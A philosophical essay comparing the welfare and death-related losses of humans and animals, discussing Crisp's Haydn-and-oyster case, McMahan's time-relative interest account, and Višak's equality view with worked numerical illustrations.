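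These words are hard to apply. If a deep friendship is one in which each friend understands the other's mind and remembers a long shared history, humans have deeper friendships than dogs. This is much less clear if depth means loyalty or delight in the other's company. Kagan's view requires that the kind of depth that depends on cognition is also the kind that makes a friendship good for the friends. He could reasonably say that people who have been understood in this way value it enormously and would hate to go without it. But that reply appeals to the preferences of experienced judges, as Mill's argument does, and is open to the same doubts.

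### Haydn and the oyster

Even if the goods open to humans are much better, a large enough quantity of a lesser good might make up the difference. Crisp invented a case to test this. A soul in heaven is waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers it a choice of two. It can be Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success, popularity and travel, and die at 77. Or it can be an oyster whose only experience is a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

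If a year of Haydn's life is worth 100 units and a year of the oyster's is worth 0.01, Haydn gets 7,700 units over his 77 years. The oyster gets the same amount in 770,000 years if goods simply add up, and with one more day it has the better life. Raising the value of Haydn's years only postpones this. At a million units a year for Haydn, the oyster needs 7.7 billion years to match him. Crisp stipulates that the oyster enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first, so boredom doesn't reduce the value of its later years.

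Many people refuse to accept that the oyster's life could ever be better than Haydn's. Crisp points out that this problem arises for any theory, hedonist or not, that puts all goods on one scale and adds them up. It therefore arises for Kagan's list too. Someone who also adds welfare across lives faces a version with less extreme numbers, in which 10,000 oysters that each live for 77 years together have as much welfare as Haydn.

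Mill's claim about quality offers a way to avoid this problem. If some pleasures are so good that no amount of a lower pleasure could equal them, one evening of conducting a symphony could outweigh any number of years in a warm bath. Philosophers call this a discontinuity in value. It gives the verdict that most people want, but it also has implications that are hard to accept.

A series of lives could begin with Haydn's and continue with pleasures that are slightly less rich in each life than in the one before, so that a year is worth a tenth less, but the life lasts a fifth longer. If goods add up, each life is worth 8 percent more than the one before. After 88 steps, the life lasts about 715 million years, and each year of it is slightly worse than a year of the oyster's life. Anyone who thinks that every step is an improvement has to prefer that life to Haydn's. Someone who believes in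 discontinuity must therefore say that at some step a slight loss of richness outweighs any amount of extra time. Crisp admits that this puzzles him, since it is hard to see why a small change should make an infinitely large difference.

The discontinuity also implies that people should live austerely. If reading philosophy is worth more than any amount of gin and tonic, a person should keep reading for as long as they can enjoy it properly, and drink only when they are too tired to go on. Crisp thinks this is too extreme. He would choose all of Jane Austen over any amount of gentle massage, but it seems quite rational to him to give up *Northanger Abbey* alone for a huge and varied supply of lower pleasures. He suggests comparing whole lives instead of single pleasures, and finds the discontinuity plausible at that level.

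Comparisons between species raise the further difficulty of where to put the break. If it falls between humans and dogs, no number of happy dogs' lives could equal one good human life, but if it falls below dogs, it gives humans no special advantage over them. A discontinuity among pleasures also implies nothing about pain. Mill allowed that people in extreme unhappiness would exchange their lot for almost any other, so even his judges would give up the higher pleasures to escape enough misery. The view therefore does not support the idea that a refined human pleasure outweighs any amount of animal suffering.

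A less extreme version keeps Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures but drops the discontinuity. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility*, argues that Mill never needed the claim that higher pleasures outweigh any amount of lower ones. He reads Mill as treating quality and quantity as separate properties that we can trade off, as we do when choosing between a little good wine and a lot of ordinary wine. Saunders believes that Mill can still answer Crisp's case. If quality merely multiplies quantity, a long enough oyster life will have more value than the human one, so the answer requires some other way of combining them. For example, the total value of warm baths might approach a limit as their number grows, even though each bath feels as good as the last.

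A defender of better goods could also accept that a long enough oyster life would contain more welfare than a human life, though no real oyster lives for 770,000 years. If a human lives for 77 years and a dog for 11, the dog's life contains as much welfare as the human's only if its years are seven times as good.

### Bads that need the same capacities

The capacities that make friendship, achievement and knowledge possible also make their opposites possible. Only a being that trusts someone can be betrayed, only one with a project can fail at it, and only one with beliefs about its life can be deluded about how it is going. If betrayal, failure and delusion are bad in themselves, greater capacities make lower levels of welfare possible as well as higher ones.

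Crisp describes Ahmed, who spends his time on intellectual and moral pursuits and enjoys them, and Bina, who has been in a coma since a road accident. Bina's memory and imagination happen to give her roughly the same experiences as Ahmed's. Suppose that the pleasure is worth 40 to each of them, and that Ahmed's real knowledge, friendships and achievements are worth another 60. If delusion only deprives Bina of those goods, her welfare is 40 and Ahmed's is 100. If delusion is also a bad worth −60, her welfare is −20, even though her life feels wonderful to her.

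That second score seems too harsh, so perhaps delusion is bad mostly because the deluded person misses out on goods. But betrayal is different, because a woman whose closest friend has secretly informed on her for years seems worse off than a woman who never had a close friend, even if the betrayed woman never finds out. It would also be strange if pain were the only bad on the list. Friendlessness, deceit and failure could then lower a person's score for the higher goods to zero but no further, and the worst human life would be no worse than the worst life of a dog in equal pain.

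*Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* similarly argues that greater complexity makes both greater pleasure and greater pain possible. Physical and emotional torture together can plausibly hurt more than physical torture alone, and physical and emotional intimacy together can bring more pleasure than physical intimacy alone.

A wider range does not by itself make anyone better off. Kagan's claim that people are *generally* better off than animals also requires that most people get more of the higher goods than of the corresponding bads. Most readers of moral philosophy may do so, but it is less obvious that people in slavery or under constant threat do. Because a person's welfare can fall lower than a dog's, a person has more to lose from imprisonment or deceit. But this adds nothing to what a person loses by dying, and it makes that loss smaller if a lot of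 betrayal or failure lies ahead.

### The solitary animal

Višak objects to the list of goods itself. In a review of Višak's book *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, Faria (2024) reports that Višak asks why a solitary animal should be worse off than a social one merely because it has no meaningful relationships. An octopus on its own isn't lonely, and a companion would probably be no use to it. Including friendship on a disputed list of goods does not seem enough to show that the octopus has less welfare.

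This objection often rests on the requirement that a good must engage its subject. It is hard to believe that something could be good for a being that could never enjoy it, want it or care about it. Crisp discusses a version of the objective list theory that meets this requirement, on which knowledge alone is worth nothing but knowledge that someone enjoys is worth more than the enjoyment by itself. He has doubts about this view because it leaves unclear why knowledge should add value only when pleasure is present.

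It also shows that the demand isn't enough to support Višak's conclusion. If friendship can't engage an octopus, it wouldn't benefit one. But it may still benefit a being that it does engage, and that being may end up with more welfare. Suppose that one animal enjoys food, warmth and exploring, and another enjoys these just as much and also has friends. The second animal has more goods, even though every good engages the animal that has it.

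The objective list theorist can add that having less welfare is different from being deprived. An octopus may have less welfare than a dog even though nothing has gone wrong in its life and it doesn't need our pity. Many people think that a man who has never cared for company and lives contentedly alone is missing something good. If they are right, it is hard to see why the octopus isn't missing it too. Višak could reply that the man belongs to a social species and the octopus does not, but she would then be judging them by different standards, which needs its own defense.

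Her objection is more damaging to the way the list was drawn up. Perhaps friendship, like flying for a bird, is good only as a means to other things. Company brings social animals comfort, help and safety, and solitary animals get what they need in other ways. The list theorist has to maintain that friendship would still be good for the friends without these benefits, but that flying or finding one's way by scent would not be good without the benefits it brings. Otherwise the list seems to record only what humans happen to be good at.

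### Lives measured by the standard of their own kind

Some philosophers avoid the problem by giving each kind of animal its own standard. Richard Kraut holds that we must ask what is good for a member of a given species, and that the answer may differ between species. Stimulating the pleasure centers of an animal's brain could be bad for it overall if this stopped it from living a healthy life for its kind. Other accounts use one formula for all beings, such as the fulfillment of a being's needs or of its own nature, and let the details vary. Faria notes that on such accounts a satisfied pig can in principle be as well off as a satisfied human. Višak draws on them to argue that all welfare subjects have the same capacity for welfare.

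Greater capacities then bring greater requirements. Friendship is good for humans because they need it, and a human with friends has met a need that the octopus never had. This answers the solitary animal objection, but it makes Crisp's case harder to answer. If Haydn and the oyster both flourish fully, and each year of full flourishing is worth the same, the oyster's life matches Haydn's in total welfare after 77 years instead of 770,000, which few people who rejected the oyster's life in the original case will find easier to accept.

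If welfare is judged by the standard of a being's species or its individual nature, it is difficult to say how gaining a capacity could be a benefit. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan imagines a supervitamin that turns a golden retriever into a person. It is still a dog, but it writes poetry and discusses its plans for the summer. Kagan uses the example to make a point about moral status, but we can also ask whether the vitamin benefits the dog. On an objective list theory, it does, provided that the dog gets to use its new abilities. By the standard of its species, it does not, because poetry is not part of a good life for a retriever. If the standard is the dog's individual nature, the dog was already flourishing and can at best flourish now, so the vitamin has given it more needs without making it better off.

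The retriever would also have lived both lives, which none of Mill's judges had done. If it said it would never go back, that would be better evidence than any human could give. But it would still be judging with a person's capacities, and nobody could have asked for its preference before it gained them.

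## The view that foresight and memory give a larger stake in the future

Even if a year of a dog's life were as good as a year of a human's, the dog might still lose less by dying. A woman of forty has plans for next summer, remembers why she chose her work, and expects to be much the same person in ten years. A dog probably never thinks about next summer. Philosophers have given three explanations of why this matters. Peter Singer argued that only a being aware of its own future can have plans and a wish to go on living, which death thwarts. Bernard Williams held that some desires are themselves reasons to go on living. Jeff McMahan holds that a being's present stake in a future good depends partly on how closely memory, intention and character link it to the being that will enjoy that good.

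### Plans and desires that death cuts off

Singer's 1985 remark about plans suggested only that a person loses more than a dog does. He had earlier made a stronger claim, which McMahan quotes and disputes in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing* (a 1992 conference paper). Singer argued that a being that is not aware of itself cannot want to go on living, and so has no personal interest in doing so. On his view, killing it painlessly does it no wrong, though it reduces the amount of happiness in the world. He called such beings "replaceable" because someone could make up for that loss by bringing an equally happy animal into existence.

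Singer also wrote that any conscious being has an interest in experiencing as much pleasure as possible. McMahan replies that a dog can't have more pleasure unless it stays alive, so it must have an interest in staying alive too. He also compares two people whose wish to live is equally strong. One has children to raise and a book to finish. The other is a very old, ill man who has almost nothing good ahead but is terrified of not existing. If the badness of death depended only on the wish to live, death would be equally bad for both, which seems clearly wrong. McMahan grants that the old man's wish makes his death a little worse.

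Williams's explanation depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. Someone who wants to scratch an itch would be just as happy if the itch went away. Williams called such a desire conditional, because it matters only if the person will be alive to have it. A parent's desire to see her children grow up, which she would not be just as happy to lose, is categorical, meaning that it gives her a reason to be alive when it can be satisfied.

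This distinction helps with an old puzzle about death, which seems to abolish a person's desires rather than frustrate them. It isn't obvious that abolishing a desire harms anyone, but McMahan answers that it depends on the desire. If a drug removed the parent's wish to see her children grow up, she would lose something even though she survived. He sees no reason why the loss should stop being bad if she dies and the wish disappears with her.

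Animals have few categorical desires, and those they have concern things close at hand. If death were bad only because it cut off such desires, a dog's death would be only slightly bad for it, which McMahan thinks understates the harm. The view also has the odd implication that death would be slightly bad for a human infant who is awake and may want to be held, but not bad at all for the same infant when it is asleep and presumably wants nothing.

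Adults, too, can lose goods they never wanted. McMahan describes people who agree to have a child only because their partner longs for one, and then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything they did before. If they had died before the birth, they would have lost something very valuable that they didn't want at the time. Similarly, a teenager who dies may have cared nothing for most of what would have filled his middle age. So missing next summer could be a loss to a dog even if the dog doesn't look forward to it.

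Some philosophers still think that an animal's death cannot be bad for it. *How bad, if at all, is death for nonhuman animals?* (Fuller, 2022) discusses and rejects the views of Christopher Belshaw and David Velleman, who both hold that losing future goods is not enough to make death bad for the victim. The victim must also be a person just before death, able to reason and with a sense of itself over time. Belshaw and Velleman could say that the reluctant parent and the teenager meet this condition, since both have plenty of other plans. But they would then have to explain why the teenager can lose out on a good he never wanted when the dog cannot.

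### The strength of the link to the future

If desires are not essential, the obvious alternative is to measure how bad a death is by the good the victim would otherwise have had. This explains why dying at 30 is usually worse than dying at 90. It also implies that the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist, which most people do not believe. Fuller describes a hospital that can treat only one patient, either a premature infant or a woman of thirty, who would then live a full life. Most people would save the woman, although the infant would lose about thirty more years.

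McMahan (2002) develops his explanation at length in *The Ethics of Killing*, where he calls it the time-relative interest account. A time-relative interest is the stake that a being has, at a particular time, in some later good or harm. The infant's stake in its middle age is weak because hardly anything in its mind connects it to the adult it would become. It has no idea that it has a future, and the adult would remember nothing of being an infant.

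McMahan holds that a future good should have less weight the weaker the psychological links between the person now and herself at the time of that good. He counts both direct links and chains of them. A memory links a person directly to the experience she remembers, and an intention links her to the later act that carries it out. A belief, desire or character trait links her to any later time at which she still has it. A woman of eighty who remembers nothing of being six is still linked to that age by a chain if she remembers being thirty and, at thirty, could still remember being six.

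He gives no numbers, but we can write the idea as a formula. Let V be the value of the good in a given future year minus the bad, and let C be the strength of the link between the being now and the being in that year, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link). The being's present stake in that year is V × C, and its stake in staying alive is the sum of these products over all the years it would live if it did not die now.

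The figures below are invented. They compare a human who would live another 40 years with a dog that would live another 8, using the average strength of the link over those years.

| | Human | Dog | Human's figure divided by dog's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years ahead | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Value of each year | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Average strength of link | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Stake in staying alive | 120 | 6 | 20 |

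The human has 20 times as much at stake as the dog. If the dog had 40 years left and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall to 4. Making the dog's years as good as the human's would instead reduce it to 10, as would making the dog's links to the future as strong. On these figures, foresight and memory contribute less to the gap than lifespan does.

Lifespan matters less if links fade quickly. Suppose that the dog's link is 0.5 in the first year ahead, 0.25 in the second, and halves each year after that. Its stake in 8 more years is then about 2.49, and its stake in 40 more years is only 2.50. The much longer life would add almost nothing to the dog's present stake, even though it would contain five times as much good.

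The main evidence that links matter at all comes from imagined cases. McKerlie (2005), reviewing McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing*, describes one that McMahan calls the Cure, in which the treatment for a fatal disease causes complete amnesia and a radical change of personality. McMahan thinks it could be rational, on purely selfish grounds, to refuse the treatment. Suppose the patient would have five good years without it and fifty with it, each year worth 5 units. If the link is 0.9 without treatment and 0.05 with it, the patient's present stake is 22.5 units in the five years and 12.5 in the fifty. Anyone who would take the fifty years without hesitation has a reason to doubt that links matter this much.

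McKerlie also argues that McMahan's theory of identity makes it less clear why psychological links should matter to self-interest. Derek Parfit, who inspired the account, thought that being the same person over time consists in such links, so it made sense that weaker links should reduce a person's concern for the future. McMahan believes that we remain the same individual as long as enough of the same brain can produce consciousness, however weak the links become, and he relies on cases like the Cure to show that the links matter to self-interest. But the account does not depend on his theory of identity. In *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*, DeGrazia (2003) rejects that theory and holds that we are simply living human animals, but he largely accepts McMahan's view of what matters in survival.

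DeGrazia also thinks time-relative interests best explain why nearly everyone would sacrifice the dog in the lifeboat case. The dog's life matters to it, but the dog has less at stake in living on because it is less strongly connected to its future than the humans are to theirs. This explanation supplies the premise Regan needed without counting the dog's interests for less. A utilitarian who adds up interests could also use the figures in the table to show that the verdict changes at more than twenty dogs for each human. It would also change for a human with only one year left to live. If that year is worth 5 and the human's link to it is 0.9, the human's stake is 4.5, which is less than the dog's 6.

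### How to measure a dog's links

Such a comparison depends on what counts as a strong link. If we measured strength by the proportion of a mind that lasts, many dogs would have stronger links to their future selves than many teenagers. A dog may greet the same people, fear the same thunder and love the same beach at ten as it did at four, while a fourteen-year-old may keep very few of her tastes, friends or opinions until she is twenty.

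In the 1992 paper, McMahan instead says that two stages of a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct psychological links as a normal person has from one day to the next. A simple mind has few such links, so it scores low even if it keeps them all. In the book, McMahan adds that the unity of a life depends on the richness, complexity and coherence of the psychology that lasts through it.

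Letting a richer mind raise both V and C may count the same advantage twice. A richer mind raises V because it makes friendship and achievement possible, which make a person's years better. If it also raises C, it enlarges the person's stake a second time. McMahan could answer that V measures how good a year will be, while C measures how far the being already has a stake in it. But he would still need to explain why a being with a few lifelong attachments is less closely tied to its future than one with many attachments that come and go.

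The measure also determines how animals compare with human infants. McMahan thought death is normally worse even for a late fetus than for an animal, because the life the fetus loses is so much longer and richer. On the figures in the table, a newborn who would live to 80 has 400 units of good ahead. Its stake would equal the dog's if its average link were 0.015, and would be smaller than the dog's if the link were weaker. Fuller concludes that on this account death is far worse for some animals than for some humans.

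### Effort, desire and the story of a life

McMahan thinks a few other things make death worse, and most of them also require foresight. One is having wanted the goods that death takes away. If two people lose equally good futures to which they had equally strong links, he thinks the one who longed for their future loses more. Desires therefore matter in two ways on his account, since a lasting desire is also one of the links.

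Death can also waste past effort. McMahan imagines a poor student who works through medical school with hardly any sleep or pleasure and dies just after finishing her training as a surgeon. Her death takes away her career, and he argues that it also makes her past worse, because her years of work no longer lead to anything. Velleman accepts that later events can change what those years contribute to her life as a whole, but denies that they can change how well off she was while she was living through them.

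McMahan also thinks narrative unity matters, a term he takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A life has it when its parts fit together like the parts of a story. McMahan compares two people who have strokes and could each live another year in contented dementia. For someone who has always lived for simple pleasures, that year might be an acceptable ending. For someone devoted to the life of the mind, he thinks it could be a misfortune, even if the person enjoyed it. He thinks the goods in an animal's life, by contrast, simply accumulate, and he finds "no scope for tragedy" in such a life.

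Kazez (2009) objects in *Animal Projects* that animals' lives are full of things that end too soon. The racehorse Eight Belles collapsed with two broken ankles moments after finishing second in the Kentucky Derby. Beavers work for months on a dam. Emperor penguins spend weeks walking back from the sea to feed their chicks, a wasted walk if the chicks have died. Defenders of McMahan would say that the penguins are not looking forward to a reunion. Kazez replies that narrative unity was supposed to matter in addition to desires, so a lack of desires isn't enough to exclude the penguins.

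McMahan limits the point about wasted effort to efforts that someone consciously makes towards a goal, in order to exclude the suggestion that a fetus invests in its own future by growing. But a penguin's walk, unlike a fetus's growth, is something the animal does, and in at least some sense it does it for the sake of its chick. If purposeful activity is enough for a project, many animals have projects that death can ruin. If the animal must also have its goal in mind, narrative unity adds little to the points about desire and effort.

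Narrative unity may not help to explain why some deaths are less bad than others. McKerlie points out that a young adult who dies has had part of a story, while an infant who dies has had none, which seems worse. The infant's death could still be less bad because its links to the future are weak, but then those weak links explain the difference, and narrative unity does not. The same reasoning applies to a dog. If the dog never had a story, death does not spoil one, but the dog hardly benefits from lacking a story.

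### Interests that a being does not have yet

The philosopher Nils Holtug objects that the account gives weight to satisfying a future interest only if the interest actually exists. A newborn puppy has almost no stake now in chasing balls when it is four. If it lives, it will have a strong interest in chasing them and will often satisfy it, but if someone kills it painlessly today, that interest will never exist. The account then counts only the newborn's small stake as lost. Holtug finds this implausible because the later satisfactions seem to matter even though the interests behind them depend on the puppy's survival.

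*In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, McMahan's reply to another critic, Tim Campbell, gives part of an answer. McMahan counts interests that an individual will have later, provided it lives long enough to have them. He also assumes that there is some reason to bring a person with a good life into existence, though it is weaker than the reason to give an equal benefit to someone who already has a stake in it. He thinks saving a human who has only just begun to exist is much like creating a new one. By the same reasoning, the puppy's later pleasures would count about as much as those of a puppy that a breeder might produce. They would have some weight, as Holtug wants, but much less than if the puppy were already four.

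Giving the same years different weights makes it hard to rank outcomes consistently. Campbell's case has three options for two newborns, Alex and Ben.

| Option | Alex | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | Dies at birth | Dies at 80 |
| Y | Dies at 30 | Dies at 80 |
| Z | Dies at 70 | Dies at birth |

Y seems better than X, because Alex gains thirty years and Ben loses nothing. On McMahan's account, Z is better than Y, because at thirty Alex will have a strong stake in living another forty years, while the newborn Ben has almost no stake in his eighty years. But X is better than Z, because each option lets one newborn die, and Ben would live longer in X than Alex would in Z. The preferences are therefore circular.

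Campbell concludes that we should stop believing that a young adult's death is worse than a newborn's. McMahan accepts the circle instead. He argues that thirty years of life are a gain for Alex compared with dying at birth but an early death compared with living to seventy, so it isn't surprising that their weight depends on the alternative. If all three options are available, he favors Y, which contains the most years of life. People who think that an outcome's value can't depend on what the alternatives are will find this hard to accept.

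Fuller discusses a simpler case in which a doctor can save a premature infant who will then die at thirty. On McMahan's account, death at thirty would be much worse for her than death now, so letting her die now would spare her the worse death. Almost everyone would save her. McMahan agrees, explaining that here we compare her two possible lives as wholes, and thirty good years are better than one day. Fuller thinks McMahan still needs to explain why we should compare whole lives in this case but present stakes when choosing between the infant and the woman of thirty. It does at least seem that nobody should choose a life by looking only for the least bad death, since that would favor dying before having anything to lose.

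When a being has an interest in the same future good at many different times, it is sensible to count that interest only once, at the time when it is strongest. Suppose that two dogs, aged two and eight, die in an accident, and that each would have had four more good years. Each dog had some stake in those years at every earlier moment of its life. If we added up all these past stakes, the older dog's death would probably count as much worse simply because that dog had lived longer, which can't be right.

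This repair works well for the two dogs but has a surprising result for injuries. Suppose someone lames a newborn puppy, making each of its next 12 years worse by 1 unit. The newborn has only a faint stake in how well it will run at four, but it will have a full stake when it reaches that age, so it loses the full 12 units. Killing the puppy painlessly would take away 12 years worth 2.5 units each, or 30 units in all. But if its average link to those years is 0.1, its stake in them is only 3 units, and it will die before it can develop stronger interests. On these figures, laming the puppy is four times as bad for it as killing it. A defender could accept this result because a lamed dog has to live with the injury, while a dead one misses nothing. But someone who thinks the puppy loses 30 units by dying will see the result as a reason to give up the discount.

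### Lost pleasures and present pain

Without the discount, the case that death is bad for animals is simple. A dog that would have enjoyed eight more years loses eight good years, whatever it remembers or expects. On the earlier figures, the human then loses 200 units and the dog 20, so the human's loss is ten times the dog's instead of twenty times. The human still has far more to lose because it would have lived longer and had better years, even if foresight and memory do not affect the value of a lost future.

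Fuller notes that, for vertebrates, the choice between the two measures affects how bad death is, not whether it is bad. On McMahan's account, a creature that lived only in the moment would have no stake in its future, but every vertebrate has some lasting links to later stages of its life. Anyone who accepts that losing future goods can harm a human therefore has good reason to think it can harm a chicken, with or without the discount.

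The choice between the measures depends largely on how far we trust common attitudes to the deaths of the very young. McMahan notes that about two in three human embryos die naturally before birth and that hardly anyone treats this as a catastrophe, including people who believe that we begin to exist at conception. He also considers an evolutionary explanation of these attitudes from the writer Robert Wright, who observes that parents grieve most for adolescents, who are at the age when children are most likely to go on to have children of their own. McMahan replies that people judge the deaths of strangers' children in the same way, which the evolutionary explanation does not obviously predict.

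McKerlie suggests instead that a baby may lose everything its future would have held, but that we don't see its death as tragic, given the kind of being it is. If he is right, people's attitudes to infants reflect how much a loss counts rather than how large it is, so they are poor evidence that a dog has a smaller interest in its future.

Whichever measure is correct, weak links to the future do not make present pain any smaller. A being is completely linked to itself at the present moment, so C is 1 for a dog in pain now, as it is for a human. McMahan says that an infant can suffer great pain and that this can be a great misfortune for it. He thinks that the loss or absence of good things, by contrast, can be gravely bad only for a being with a well-developed mind. Foresight might still change how much pain hurts, for example through dread, but that would be a difference in the pain itself,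 and weak links to the future are not evidence of it.

The account also doesn't justify taking an animal's future pain lightly. Suppose an operation will cause a dog 10 units of pain this week and spare it 20 units in three years. If its link to that time is 0.3, its present stake in avoiding the later pain is only 6, so the operation is against its present interests. But without the operation, the dog will feel all 20 units in three years, and its interest in avoiding them will then be at full strength. A vet who counts the interests the dog will have, as McMahan does for Alex at thirty, should operate.

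## The view that every welfare subject has the same capacity for welfare

Mill, Kagan and McMahan disagree about why a person has more at stake than a dog, but all three think a being's mental capacities affect how well off it can be. Višak denies this. She calls their position the difference view, on which welfare subjects such as humans, dogs and mice have fundamentally different capacities for welfare because their cognitive or emotional capacities differ. On her own equality view, their capacities for welfare are fundamentally equal despite those differences.

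Višak grants that people have many abilities that dogs and mice lack, but she doubts that these abilities affect how well off a being can be. On her view, they affect only where its welfare comes from. A person's might come from friends, work and music, and a mouse's from food, warmth and exploring. If each has everything it needs, neither is better off. In a line that Faria quotes from the book, a happy mouse "can in principle be just as well off" as a happy human.

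The two views disagree most sharply about whether a barely happy human is better off than the happiest pig. On the difference view, the human may still be much better off, but on the equality view she is probably worse off, because she may have many unmet needs while the pig has none. The equality view also implies that a mouse can be as badly off as any human.

### Measuring welfare as a share

Suppose a dog can have at most 10 units of welfare and a human at most 100, and that a particular dog has 8 and a particular human has 40. An absolute scale measures how much welfare each has, so the human is five times as well off as the dog. A relative scale measures each one's welfare as a share of the most it could have, so the dog, at 80 percent, is twice as well off as the human, at 40 percent. The choice of scale also affects whom to help, because one more unit of welfare raises the dog's relative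 score by 10 percentage points and the human's by only 1.

The relative scale automatically gives every welfare subject the same capacity, because its maximum is 100 percent for everyone, but this doesn't show that the scale measures welfare. A full thimble holds less water than a full bucket, though both are equally full, and Višak has to show that welfare is like fullness rather than the amount of water.

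Part of her evidence is the way animal welfare scientists talk. They don't take an explicit position on the question, but she thinks they treat welfare as relative. In 2006, for example, Mark Bracke scored farm animals from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) on how well they could meet each of their needs. Hens in battery cages and dairy cows at pasture both got 4 for food and for water. For rest, the cows got 4 and the hens got 2, because the hens had no perch and only a wire floor. The cows averaged 3.19 over all the needs he considered and the hens averaged 2.16, and Bracke concluded that the cows were better off. He didn't adjust the scores for any difference between the minds of cows and hens.

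Bob Fischer and Travis Timmerman (2024), in a review of Višak's book, ask why philosophers should defer to these scientists about what welfare is. The scientists want to recommend better ways of keeping animals, so they need a measure that works within one species. This reply doesn't quite fit Bracke, who did compare two species, but his conclusion doesn't require equal capacities either. If a score of 1 means no welfare, the cows are at 73 percent of their maximum and the hens at 39 percent. The cows are then better off on an absolute scale too, unless a hen's capacity for welfare is nearly twice a cow's, which few defenders of the difference view would suggest.

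Višak also argues that the most plausible theories of welfare, leaving hedonism aside, already use a relative scale. One of her examples is a formula that Peter Sandøe proposed in 1996, on which a subject's welfare at a given time is higher the more closely its situation, as the subject sees it, matches what it prefers at that time. Višak takes this to mean that the number and strength of the preferences are irrelevant. A mouse whose five preferences were all satisfied would then be as well off as a human whose five thousand preferences were all satisfied.

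Fischer and Timmerman find this reading implausible. They think Sandøe was explaining how close a subject comes to its own maximum, without taking a position on how high that maximum is. Similarly, a library gets better as fewer of its books are missing, but a complete library is still better than a single complete shelf.

Višak (2017), in *Cross-Species Comparisons of Welfare*, defended the theory that welfare consists in self-fulfillment. Someone who accepts this theory could still think that some selves have more to fulfill than others, and that fulfilling a richer self is worth more, although the word "fulfillment" suggests a proportion more naturally than "satisfaction" does.

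### Pleasure as a guide to choice

Hedonism counts amounts of pleasure and pain, so it seems to need an absolute scale. Višak therefore bases her argument about hedonism on evolution. She holds that pleasure and pain give an animal a rough guide to actions that keep its body in balance, meet its needs and help it survive. On her view, how good something feels depends on how useful it is for that animal's survival, compared with the alternatives. She argues that every animal that chooses between actions needs such a guide, and concludes that it would not "make sense" for one species to have only mild pleasures and pains while another has extreme ones.

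Fischer and Timmerman reply with a comparison to eyesight. Vision also tracks what is useful to an animal, but an owl sees extraordinarily well and a naked mole rat can only distinguish light from dark. There is no reason to think the mole rat's vision is as useful to it as the owl's is to the owl. Evolution does not generally give different kinds of animals equally useful capacities, so we have no reason to expect that it did so with pleasure. Višak could answer that a mole rat in a tunnel hardly needs to see, whereas every animal needs to tell good options from bad, but even if every animal needs some guide, some may need a better one than others.

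Pleasures could guide two animals equally well and still differ in intensity. Suppose a mouse gets 3 units of pleasure from eating seeds, 2 from a warm nest and 1 from exploring. If all three pleasures were ten times as intense, the mouse would rank its options in the same order and could make the same choices. The role of pleasure in ranking options therefore doesn't determine how intense it is. This is a problem both for Višak's inference that all animals have the same range and for the assumption that cleverer animals need stronger feelings to choose well.

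Rethink Priorities' *Don’t Balk at Animal-friendly Results* defends equality more cautiously. It argues that, if hedonism is true, three popular theories of what makes an experience feel good or bad each lead to equal welfare ranges on some plausible assumptions. The organization presents this as a reason not to dismiss equality quickly, rather than as an argument that equality is true. Deciding whether intensity varies between species would require evidence about actual animals, which Višak does not try to provide.

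### Elderly Eileen

Fischer and Timmerman also object to the relative scale itself. They imagine Elderly Eileen, who has had an unusually good life and has many strong and complex desires. All her desires are satisfied except one, a very faint wish for the Phoenix Suns to win the NBA championship, which they won't do in her lifetime. She thinks about this for a few seconds a year and shrugs it off. Someone offers her a pill that would replace this wish with an equally faint wish for the Suns to lose the championship every year. As a side effect, it would remove all her other desires and leave her unable to form them again.

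Suppose, for illustration, that Eileen has 99 satisfied desires, each with a strength of 10, and that her wish about the Suns has a strength of 0.1. Before taking the pill, she has 990 out of a possible 990.1 units of satisfaction, or 99.99 percent. Afterwards, she has 0.1 out of a possible 0.1, or 100 percent. If her welfare is the share of her desires that she satisfies, then for her own good she should take the pill, even though she would lose everything else she cares about and gain only a hundredth of a percentage point.

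This proportional rule gave a perfect score to Anna, whose depression left her wanting only to stay in bed. Eileen's case is harder to explain away, because she starts with a rich life that is going almost perfectly. Fischer and Timmerman conclude that the rule must be wrong. They think the problem extends to any relative theory based on goods other than pleasure, such as achievement or the fulfillment of a being's nature. To guarantee equal capacities, such a theory divides the good a being has by the good it could have, so a being can improve its score by reducing the good it could have.

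Višak's evolutionary argument avoids this problem. If all animals happen to feel pleasure and pain over the same range, a hedonist can still measure welfare by the amount of pleasure. A pill that left Eileen with only a few faint pleasures would then make her much worse off.

Other relative theories avoid this problem only if the pill cannot change the standard they use. McMahan discusses several such standards, for another purpose, in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996). One is the level of well-being that the typical capacities of a being's species make possible. Eileen is still human after taking the pill, so her score by this standard falls almost to zero, as it should.

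McMahan rejects the species standard because of cases like the Superchimp, a chimpanzee genetically engineered to have the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. Brain damage later reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among the others. By the standard of its species it is doing as well as they are, yet it seems to have suffered a terrible loss. McMahan adds that if such chimpanzees bred until they outnumbered the ordinary ones, the ordinary ones would count as badly off, although nothing in their own lives had changed.

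We could instead compare a being with the highest capacities it has ever had. This explains what is wrong with the Superchimp's later life, and why a stroke that left Bertrand Russell with the well-being of a contented dog would have been a misfortune for him. Eileen would still be compared with the capacities she had before the pill. But this standard gives the wrong result for an infant whose brain damage prevents any further development, since the infant never had higher capacities to lose. It also seems to imply that giving Eileen's pill to a newborn would do no harm.

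McMahan therefore prefers a standard that also counts the capacities a being was born with the potential to develop. He admits he can't say exactly where this potential ends. If a drug corrects a chemical deficiency in someone's brain, we tend to think the drug lets the person realize a potential they already had. The case is less clear if surgeons graft in new brain tissue.

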